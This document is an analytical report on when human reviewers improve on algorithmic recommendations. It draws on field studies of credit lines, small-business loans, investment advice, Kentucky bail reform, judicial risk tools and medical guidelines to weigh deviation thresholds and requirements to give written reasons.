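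These numbers hold only if a check always recognizes the error. In 2021, Fannie Mae stopped requiring lenders to order field reviews for 10% of the loans in their random quality-control samples and began requiring a collateral risk assessment for every loan in those samples. Checking ten times as many loans finds more errors if the new check is more than a tenth as likely to recognize each one. A check that relies on the same records as the original valuation may not recognize errors that come from those records.

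A lender that cannot afford blind estimates for every file could obtain them for a random fifth. Checking those files against the 15% threshold would catch about 34 of the 200 errors, more than the 21 caught by a departure rule that covers every file. Blind estimates on about one file in eight would catch as many errors as the departure rule.

The other four-fifths of borrowers would get no such protection. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* objects to partial checking of test answers for this reason. In its example, two students give similar answers, but only one answer is in the 20% that two people score. The two scorers disagree, and a supervisor settles on the higher mark. The other student had no chance of that correction. A lender might use the random sample mainly to measure errors, and order blind estimates for every house of any type where the sample keeps finding them.

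## Field studies of lenders and bankers who can overrule a model

A threshold can send a file back for a second look, but this helps only if the people who overrule the model tend to be right. Researchers have studied such people at working lenders, where the models recommended credit limits, loan terms or investments rather than house prices. People who could overrule the model usually did at least as well as it did, mainly when they had information that wasn't in the model. They did worse when they had a reason to please the customer.

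### A slider for trade credit

A supplier that ships goods and lets the customer pay later is making a short-term loan, known as trade credit. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that bought credit assessments from Credit2B. Credit2B uses a neural network to predict whether a customer will pay on time, then turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit line.

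At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider. It started at the machine's credit line, and the supplier's credit staff could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half still saw the machine's credit line as a single number. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The slider also made it easier to deviate from the model. Many suppliers needed a Credit2B report in the file before they could approve credit. Some employers required staff to follow the report strictly, some allowed small deviations, and others required a senior manager to approve any deviation. Moving the slider changed the report itself, so the new figure met the paperwork requirement, and the experiment in effect relaxed several different rules on deviation.

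Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers in both groups gave differed from the model's recommended line by about 51% on average. After the slider became available, this gap grew by about 18 percentage points more among suppliers who had it than among those who did not. The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, moving credit toward customers with lower scores without lending more in total.

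Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among the slider group's customers than among the control group's. Fewer of the slider group's debts went to collection agencies, and its customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale. Part of this improvement may not reflect good judgment. The researchers measured changes from December, when the slider group had just moved toward customers with weaker scores, and some of those customers may have been recovering from a bad month.

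The gains came almost entirely from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customer was a public company or a private one with social media accounts. Costello and colleagues conclude that human judgment helps most when there is little information for a model to collect. They did not register these subgroups in advance, but an automated search for the groups whose lending changed most picked out similar customers.

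The slider made payment performance worse among customers that many suppliers were competing to serve. Suppliers may have accepted more risk to win sales, and the slider group's total orders did rise by 68% more than the control group's. The size of that effect is doubtful, because the suppliers' total credit hadn't grown and the order data came partly from customers' own projections.

The experiment changed the display as well as the staff's freedom to adjust the machine's figure. A slider shows a range of possible credit lines, which may suggest that the figure is uncertain. Costello and colleagues found similar results when they controlled for the width of the range, but all suppliers with a slider, and only those, saw a range. The slider group also received an email, an invitation to a webinar and a banner encouraging them to use it. The results therefore combine the effects of making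 it easier to depart from the machine's figure, making that figure look less exact and inviting staff to disagree with it.

### What "structured disagreement" meant

According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, loan officers in another field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The researchers did this by changing the information on the screen, not by telling the officers to push back.

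*The Power of Disagreement* (Lu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on loan decisions. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, evaluators first decided on an application independently, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. When ASU News asked how he had encouraged "structured disagreement", Lu described showing the rationale and did not mention a separate instruction to disagree.

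People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Seeing the rationale helped evaluators choose when to disagree with the algorithm, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They were more likely to overrule the algorithm when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict one another, and those changes were more likely to improve the decision. The joint decisions rejected fewer good applicants without significantly increasing the number of risky approvals. Lu says that evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse, as one would expect with an algorithm that was already very accurate.

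Explanations made little difference in Spillner and colleagues' student-dropout experiment, but they listed only facts that supported the AI's prediction, so they were unlikely to reveal a contradiction. If a valuation screen showed that the model's figure of $487,350 was based on the house being in good condition, a reviewer with photographs of fire damage would know why the figure was wrong.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Loan decisions improved significantly when evaluators had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias, and it seems to have made evaluators reconsider their decisions and notice patterns they had missed.

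Every evaluator in *The Power of Disagreement* recorded a blind decision, so the experiment can't show whether doing so made them less deferential to the model. It does show that a lender can collect blind decisions in ordinary work. A disagreement rule needs a record of these decisions, although a yes-or-no loan decision doesn't produce a measurable gap to compare with a threshold.

### Overturning an AI's rejections

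At a lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided on small-business loans until 2020, and an AI model made the decisions from 2021. Since mid-2023, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge enough to make up for high risks.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analyzed 18,490 loans approved in 2024 by 24 officers at a lending company. For each application, the company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then decides. Officers must write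 down their reasons for every decision, whether or not they agree with the AI.

The officers often departed from the AI's advice. The AI had recommended rejecting about 61% of the loans in the sample. Officers also approved larger amounts on average (CNY 161,846 versus the AI's CNY 126,947), charged lower interest rates (14.5% versus 18.2%) and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI. The average profit was CNY 13,153 under the officers' decisions and an estimated CNY 12,109 under the AI's. On average, the officers added profit equal to 0.2% of the money lent. They reduced the profit on about 43% of loans, and their losses on the worst loans were much larger than their gains on the best.

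The estimate of the AI's profit depends heavily on how much customers would have borrowed under its lower credit limits. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowing rises and falls in proportion to the limit. In their example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8% interest, and the officer allowed ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The customer borrowed ¥100,000, and the company made ¥5,933. Because the AI's limit was half as large, they assume the customer would have borrowed ¥50,000 under it, for a profit of ¥3,491. The officer therefore appears to have added ¥2,442 to the profit.

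But the AI's limit would also have let the customer borrow the full ¥100,000 at a higher interest rate. The company would then have made about ¥6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it about ¥1,049. The same loan can count for or against the officer, depending on how much the customer is assumed to borrow under the AI's limit.

Chen and colleagues have evidence for their assumption, since customers with higher limits generally borrowed more, but officers may have given higher limits to customers who wanted to borrow more. When the researchers instead assumed that customers would borrow the same amount whenever the AI's limit allowed it, their findings about when officers add value became much weaker. The average gain of 0.2% is therefore poor evidence that people improve on this AI. The comparisons between loans are more useful, because an error in the assumed borrowing is less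 likely to differ between, for example, loans approved at busy and quiet times.

### When an officer's knowledge helps

Lenders use the term soft information for things that are hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's explanation is believable or whether the family would help with repayments. Soft information is the best reason to let someone overrule a model. For example, a model may have data only on a borrower's rising debt, but one of the Chinese officers wrote that the debt had grown because of a home renovation, which was now finished.

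Chen and colleagues used the officers' notes and other records to find loans where such information, conflicting interests or poor concentration might have mattered. The table shows how much more or less value officers added on each group of loans than on other loans, in percentage points of the money lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in value added |
|---|---|
| Notes discuss support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
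| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote unusually long notes | +0.37 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | −1.47 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approving loans | −0.70 |
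| Employee who took the application works in a remote area | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a public holiday | −0.38 |
| Officer approved the loan at a busy time of day | −0.23 |

A shared home province could give an officer useful knowledge of the borrower as well as a reason to be generous. The negative result suggests that generosity mattered more. The result for remote areas may reflect weak supervision, because officers are supposed to visit the employees who take applications and have fewer chances to visit those who are far away.

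Chen and colleagues interpret the result for borrowers with other loans as algorithm aversion, because the AI should have an advantage in complicated cases. They interpret requests for documents the AI has already processed the same way. This second interpretation is less convincing, since careful reviewers also reread documents to find errors in the model's data. The difference was no longer significant when the analysis included all the other circumstances.

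Long notes were associated with better decisions, but requiring longer notes wouldn't necessarily improve decisions. Officers probably write more when they have learned something useful, and those who have learned nothing could still write enough to meet the requirement.

In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers on the default rate of their recent loans as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more value, and shared home provinces and remote areas did less damage. But officers also lost more value on the loans where the researchers suspected algorithm aversion, and fatigue began to have an effect. Making officers responsible for results may have encouraged them to rely on their own judgment, whether good or bad. This evidence comes only from comparing two halves of a year, and the company also separated its lending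 and sales departments at about the same time.

The company's collection methods also limit what other lenders can learn from it. It may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to press for payment, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. The company usually recovers at least the sum it lent, so approving a risky borrower against the AI's advice costs it less than it would many other lenders.

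### When machines do better

CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes a randomized experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams that covered 2 million car loan applications in 40 American states. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, automated underwriting outperformed human underwriters because the humans had an incentive to underprice loans to win customers and were worse at processing recorded information in complex cases.

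This study compared people with a machine, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the underwriters had been able to correct the machine's decisions. It does support McLaughlin and Spiess's point that discouraging departures from the model can help when reviewers want something different from the lender. The slider experiment also supports this, because extra freedom did harm when several suppliers wanted the same customer.

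Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Liu of another Chinese small-business lender, in which a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers considered less of the recorded information than the model and gave too much weight to the most noticeable parts. Older studies of discretion in bank lending had mixed results. Costello and colleagues cite one in which discretion helped predict defaults, and another in which loans that officers approved at their discretion performed no differently from other loans.

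Much of this disagreement may come from differences in what officers knew and what their employers rewarded. A property reviewer who has only the same public records as the model is unlikely to improve on its figure. Even an inspection may become less useful if models learn to use photographs, much as the suppliers' private knowledge added little when a customer had social media accounts.

### A banker's signature on an AI's advice

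Human review can also affect people who see only the result. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers a new way to invest in personal loans. They built a model that gave investment advice, and bankers made the final decision about what to recommend. The bankers changed the kind of advice the model gave but did not lower its average quality.

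Customers visiting a branch then made their own investment decisions, received advice, and made final decisions with real money at stake. The researchers randomly assigned each customer to receive the AI's advice, advice that bankers had produced with the AI, or that same joint advice labeled as coming from a human.

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier investments. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues found no evidence that people followed the joint advice because they thought it was better. Instead, a person's involvement seems to have made them more comfortable.

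Customers ended up better off in this case because the advice was good, but the same effect would do harm if the advice were bad. A loan officer might trust a $487,350 valuation more because a reviewer had signed it, even if the reviewer had only copied the model's figure. Lenders could reduce this risk by recording whether the reviewer valued the house independently and including that record with the figure.

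### What records of overrides leave out

Most lenders will never run an experiment, but many can check how the loans they changed turned out. These records are misleading for several reasons, including that reviewers choose which files to change.

Suppose a reviewer knows something useful about 10 houses in every 100. Changing the model's figure saves the lender $5,000 on each of those 10 and costs it $1,000 on average for each of the other 90. If free to choose, the reviewer changes only the 10, and the average gain per override is $5,000. A manager who sees that average might require 30 changes in every 100 files. The extra 20 would cost $20,000, reducing the total gain from $50,000 to $30,000. If the reviewer had to change all 100, the lender would lose $40,000.

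A rule that discourages overrides can distort the records in the opposite direction. Suppose five of the 10 useful changes save $9,000 each and the other five save $1,000 each. The lender begins to require a written reason for each override, and the reviewer stops making the $1,000 changes. The average gain per override rises from $5,000 to $9,000, so the rule appears to have improved the reviewer's judgment, even though the total gain has fallen by $5,000.

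Credit records also don't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender eventually learns whether an officer was wrong to approve someone the model would have rejected, but it usually never learns whether an officer was wrong to reject someone the model would have approved. If the lender judges officers by repayment alone, it will notice their bad approvals but not their bad rejections, which gives them a reason to be cautious whatever the model recommends.

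Chen and colleagues' data have this gap because privacy rules prevent the Chinese lender from keeping records of rejected applicants. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of the approved loans, but the data don't show what share of its rejections officers overturned. That share would be 50% if officers upheld one rejection for every one they overturned, and 10% if they upheld nine.

The missing cases are mostly applications that both the officer and the AI rejected. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that leaving them out doesn't affect their comparison, because an officer who agrees with the AI adds no value over it. But some officers may have shown automation bias by rejecting good borrowers only because the AI recommended it, and this can't be detected from these data.

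This is less of a problem for house valuations, because a house can sell even if the first buyer's loan falls through. If a reviewer cuts a valuation from $487,350 to $450,000 and the purchase collapses, a sale to another buyer may soon provide a price for comparison. Some houses will be taken off the market, though, and a price agreed a year later is weaker evidence of the value at the time of the review. Random checks of both accepted and changed files could make up for these missing or late prices.

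Random assignment solves part of the selection problem in the slider experiment. Costello and colleagues compared every supplier that was offered the slider with every supplier that was not, so the result doesn't depend on which suppliers chose to use it or for which customers. They did not observe refusals of credit directly, but the results were similar when they treated a customer's disappearance from the data as a refusal.

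### Permission to disagree

In the slider experiment, suppliers could change the credit lines the machine had set or leave them all alone, so the results don't show what would happen if a lender required staff to change a certain number of figures or move each one by a minimum amount. Under such a rule, people who knew nothing useful about a customer would have to make changes anyway.

Reviewers can be required to make their own judgment without being required to change the algorithm's result. The evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* had to make their own decision before they saw the algorithm's, and the Chinese officers had to speak to every applicant, but both groups could then agree with the algorithm. Similarly, a property reviewer who has to estimate a value before seeing the model's can still accept the model's value.

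None of these studies isolates the effect of a deviation threshold or of a written justification. Some of the suppliers limited how far staff could depart from the model without a manager's approval, and the slider gave staff a way around those limits. But Costello and colleagues did not vary the limits or compare them with one another. The Chinese lender required written reasons for all its officers' decisions, so there is no group without them for comparison. Officers had to write something even when they accepted the AI's advice, so the requirement was not specific to departures.

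A lender with enough reviewers could test this directly by randomly assigning them to give written reasons never, only when they depart from the model by more than 5%, or on every file. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the problem is having to write reasons at all or having to write them only when disagreeing with the model. The lender would need independent valuations of a random sample of each group's files, because reviewers in different groups would choose to change different files.

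## Evidence on written reasons from courts and clinics

Courts come closer than lenders to a real test of required reasons. A legislature can introduce a recommendation and a duty to explain departures from it on a known date, for some cases and not others, as Kentucky did with bail in 2011. Researchers can then use court records to compare judges' decisions before and after. Medicine is also useful because doctors often depart from guidelines, and researchers can check whether those departures made sense.

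### Kentucky's bail reform

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the person can leave jail before trial. One option is money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set his bail at $7,500. He couldn't pay it and spent 83 days in jail awaiting trial.

Kentucky's judges already had a risk score to help them. The version in use from March 2011 added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, 2 for having no verified local address and 2 for earlier misdemeanor convictions. An earlier failure to appear in court could add another 2. Someone with all four would score 13, the top of the "moderate" band, and 1 more point for an earlier felony conviction would make them "high" risk.

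A court employee telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail and described the case. The judge, who could hear the risk level but not the points behind it, decided in a few minutes.

The new law took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The state did not change how it calculated the risk score. A judge who wanted to depart from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the employee on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

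So judges gave their reasons for most bail decisions orally, but Kentucky law required writing in some cases. Under a section of the same reform (Justia, 2011), a court that refused to release a defendant charged with a drug offense for which the law presumes probation had to record its reasons in a written order. A 2015 bill from the Kentucky Legislature proposed that these reasons be "specific to the defendant", which suggests that its sponsors had seen, or at least feared, reasons that could apply to anyone. The current bail statute (FindLaw, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*) also requires a written order when a court refuses to release someone who has earned credit toward bail by spending time in jail.

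### How much judges' decisions changed

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. She left out offenses for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of those cases would have changed.

Her first design compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the reform, judges released about 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. The reform raised this share by 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. High-risk defendants saw no similar increase.

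The second design uses only defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Those who scored 13 received the recommendation and those who scored 14 did not, although their predicted risk was almost the same. Comparing the two groups only after the reform would be misleading, because a score of 14 also changes the label the judge hears, and defendants just above the line are more likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the reform too, so Albright measured the gap at the line before and after it and took the change as the effect of the recommendation.

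The table gives the gap in lenient decisions (release without money bail) at each of the two lines between risk levels, in percentage points.

| Line between risk levels | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (recommendation on one side only, after the reform) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

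Judges gave lenient bail to only 16% of defendants who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. At the line between low and moderate risk (the table's second row), only the label changes. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after, so Albright infers that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). In the other 20%, hearing the label for the first time could account for part of the change. The label's own effect at the upper line is at most 6.5 / 0.80, or about 8.1 points, so up to 1.6 of the 6.2 points may come from judges newly hearing it. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30% to 40%.

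The true range is wider than this because the estimates aren't exact. The risk score changed in March 2011, so the "before" figures cover less than three months. A second check supports the result. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 points, from 66%, among people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk factors, even though a "low risk" label could hardly have given judges new information about them.

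Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. The evidence fits this explanation, but it also fits judges simply obeying the law. According to Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" low-risk defendants released on an unsecured bond or on their own recognizance, meaning without money up front, which is a much firmer instruction than a number on a screen.

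### The duty to give a reason

Neither design can separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the duty to explain a departure, because both began on the same day and applied to the same defendants. High-risk defendants had no recommendation, so judges had no departure to explain. Albright's adjustment deals with judges who had not been using the risk level, but it does not solve this problem.

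Blame and the effort of giving a reason both push judges toward leniency, but the effect of blame depends on the defendant's risk. Suppose a judge expects 10 units of blame if a released defendant causes trouble, and the recommendation cuts this to 8. Expected blame falls by 0.6 units for a defendant with a 30% chance of causing trouble, but by only 0.2 for one with a 10% chance. The effort of giving a reason is the same for both. If blame were the only cause, the push toward leniency should be weaker for the safest defendants.

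Lenient decisions rose by 14.8 points for defendants who scored 0 and by 10.1 points for those who scored 13. This is only weak evidence for effort over blame, because the size of the increase also depends on how many cases were close calls to begin with, which could easily differ between the two groups.

The better argument against effort as the explanation is that saying "flight risk" takes only a second or two in a phone call that lasts minutes. That alone seems unlikely to have changed thousands of decisions, though having to say anything aloud may have made some judges hesitate. Lenders can therefore learn more from Kentucky about making a model's answer the default than about requiring a page of justification.

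Albright also cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that comes closer to automation bias. It used cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. The mistakes affected the sentences judges imposed, even after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the case. Some judges were evidently following a wrong recommendation, like a reviewer who signs the $487,350 valuation for the burned house.

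### Whether compliance lasted

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined the same reform and reached a much less favorable conclusion. They looked at whether defendants actually got out of jail before trial. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

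These results are compatible with Albright's because money bail doesn't always lead to detention. Many defendants pay their bail and go home, so when a judge stops requiring money from them, the decision is more lenient but the release rate stays the same. Albright also compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones over the same months, whereas the release rate tracked over several years is also affected by anything else that changed during that time.

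The later fall may well reflect fading compliance, but it isn't proof, because Kentucky stopped using that version of the risk score in mid-2013 and the mix of people arrested may also have shifted. Testing whether judges returned to their old habits would require tracking how often they departed from the recommendation for similar defendants.

Kentucky judges continued to depart often from the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge granted such release to only 37% of these defendants. Some judges almost never granted it, while others did so for more than 70%. If every departure required a reason, judges must have given reasons routinely. A requirement to give reasons does little to stop people who have already made up their minds if they can satisfy it with a stock phrase.

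Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to the judges' incentives. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but never notice a harmless person left in jail. The recommendation gave judges some protection from that blame, but apparently not enough.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Results in Virginia and Pennsylvania were similar to Kentucky's. Virginia introduced a risk tool statewide in 2002 to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders and divert them from prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool introduced in 2020.

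A review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. This counts against the view that judges generally defer to machines, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance. A judge can overrule a tool in most cases and still follow it in the few where it is badly wrong, and an average effect near zero would hide that.

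High override rates might even be healthy, since these tools are far from perfect and leave judges plenty of room to do better. The review cites an earlier survey of six pretrial tools that measured how well each one ranked defendants by risk. The tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did not outperform the algorithm whose release-or-detain recommendations they could override. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one, whatever their skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared the misconduct among those defendants with what would have happened had the algorithm released the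 70% it considered safest.

Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from the results of more lenient judges. Those results help to show how strict judges' detainees would have behaved, because defendants reached judges more or less at random and the two groups of judges therefore saw similar people.

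On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Some 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The usual records would not help a lender find that 10%. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked alike in the data. They had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while awaiting trial.

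Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges and found that the better ones attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race.

The written reason "flight risk" only restates the judge's disagreement with the score, because failure to appear is one of the outcomes the score already predicts. "Out-of-state address" is specific and sincere, and a supervisor can check it, but it is also the kind of factor that the worse judges overrated. Even an informative reason can therefore be a bad one, and a reader can't tell from the text alone. Finding out requires collecting the decisions that rest on the same reason and checking how they turned out.

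### Doctors who depart from guidelines

Medical evidence is mixed on whether doctors are right to depart from guidelines. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others (2021), who studied guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors chose no better than at random. But Finkelstein and others (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. Doctors have good reason to want the right treatment for themselves, so they may know something the guidelines leave out.

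Both findings could be true of doctors, because a doctor who is also the patient knows far more about the case than one who sees a stranger for ten minutes.

Fear of blame also arises in medicine. Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it would be to let someone go once a machine has rated that person high risk. Writing down a reason may not ease that worry and could even increase it, because it leaves a signed record that the therapist saw the warning and set it aside.

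These medical studies compared decisions with guidelines, and none tested a duty to write a reason. Prescribing software can impose such a duty by asking doctors to explain why they are overriding a safety alert, but the answers can vary a lot in usefulness. "Patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble" gives a pharmacist a fact to check, while "Aware" does not. Sorting the answers this way shows how seriously doctors take the question, but not whether it changed what they prescribed. Testing that would require some doctors to see the same alert without having to explain an override.

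### Better thinking or easier agreement

If departures fall after an organization starts asking for reasons, people may have examined their hunches and dropped the bad ones, or they may have found it easier to agree.

Suppose reviewers change 100 valuations a month, making 60 more accurate and 40 less accurate. The lender then requires a written reason for each change, and the number of changes falls to 60. If the reviewers are thinking harder, those 60 might consist of 50 good changes and 10 bad ones. If they are only avoiding work, they might drop good and bad changes at the same rate, leaving 36 good and 24 bad. The number of changes would fall by 40% in both cases, but the lender would lose 10 good changes in the first case and 24 in the second.

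The Kentucky evidence can't show which of these readings is correct. More judges followed the recommendation, but the recommendation was a policy choice as well as a prediction. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching judges' existing practice would have limited the lenient bail recommendation to scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. The rise in agreement doesn't show whether the extra lenient decisions were correct, because that depends on how one weighs detention against the risk of misconduct.

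If 90% of reviewers make things worse when they depart from a model, as in the mid-Atlantic city, a rule that only makes agreement easier will still improve the average decision. It will also discourage the 10% whose departures improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits everyone, because its effect depends on the reviewers' skill. A lender could ask less of reviewers who improve on the model, but it would first have to measure their results to identify them.

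### Reasons for accepting the figure

A lender could ask reviewers for written reasons when they accept the model's figure as well as when they reject it, so that accepting is no longer less work. In the earlier mortgage example, reviewers who had to write a reason for rejecting a valuation did so only when the chance that it was bad exceeded 30%, rather than the 20% the lender wanted. If accepting takes the same amount of writing, the threshold returns to 20%.

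Asking reviewers to explain a random sample of acceptances does much less to make disagreement easier. Suppose reviewers know they will have to explain one acceptance in five. Accepting then takes 0.1 units of effort on average, and rejecting still takes 0.5. They reject when the chance of a bad valuation exceeds (1 + 0.5 − 0.1) / 5, or 28%, which is only slightly below 30%. The sample would have other uses, such as showing what reviewers had looked at.

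Kentucky did not test symmetrical reasons, because judges had to explain only departures from the recommendation. The Chinese small-business lender required reasons for both accepting and overriding, but had no comparison group. The case for symmetrical reasons therefore rests on the arithmetic, which assumes that people put equal effort into both kinds. In practice, reviewers would probably use "consistent with recent sales" as a stock reason for accepting valuations, much as judges used "flight risk" for overriding recommendations.

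Under a disagreement rule, a lender could ask for reasons only where there is something to explain, whichever figure the reviewer signs. With a 15% threshold, about 1,480 of the 10,000 files in the earlier example would need an explanation. The question is also harder to answer with a stock phrase. A reviewer who first put the burned house at $390,000 and now wants to sign $487,350 would have to say what information the model used that the photographs did not show.

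### From bail decisions to house values

The difference between showing a prediction and recommending an action carries over most directly from Kentucky. Judges had the risk level both before and after the reform, and the large change came when the law tied a default decision to it. A lender makes much the same change if it has displayed an AVM's figure for years and now tells reviewers to use it unless they can say why not. It should expect reviewers to agree with the figure more often, even though the model is no more accurate.

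The size of the effect on bail judges does not carry over to valuation review. Bail judges choose between money bail and no money bail in minutes, under a statute and with an election in mind. A valuation reviewer can make a partial adjustment and keep it just inside a 5% threshold to avoid writing a justification.

Many houses later sell, so a lender can group its overrides by the reason given, such as condition, an extension missing from the records, or a change in the local market, and check which groups were closer to the sale price than the model's figures. If overrides for one reason were closer 60% of the time, the lender would need about 200 of them with later sale prices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck. A large lender might collect that many for damage or missing extensions within a year or two, though it could take much longer for an individual reviewer.
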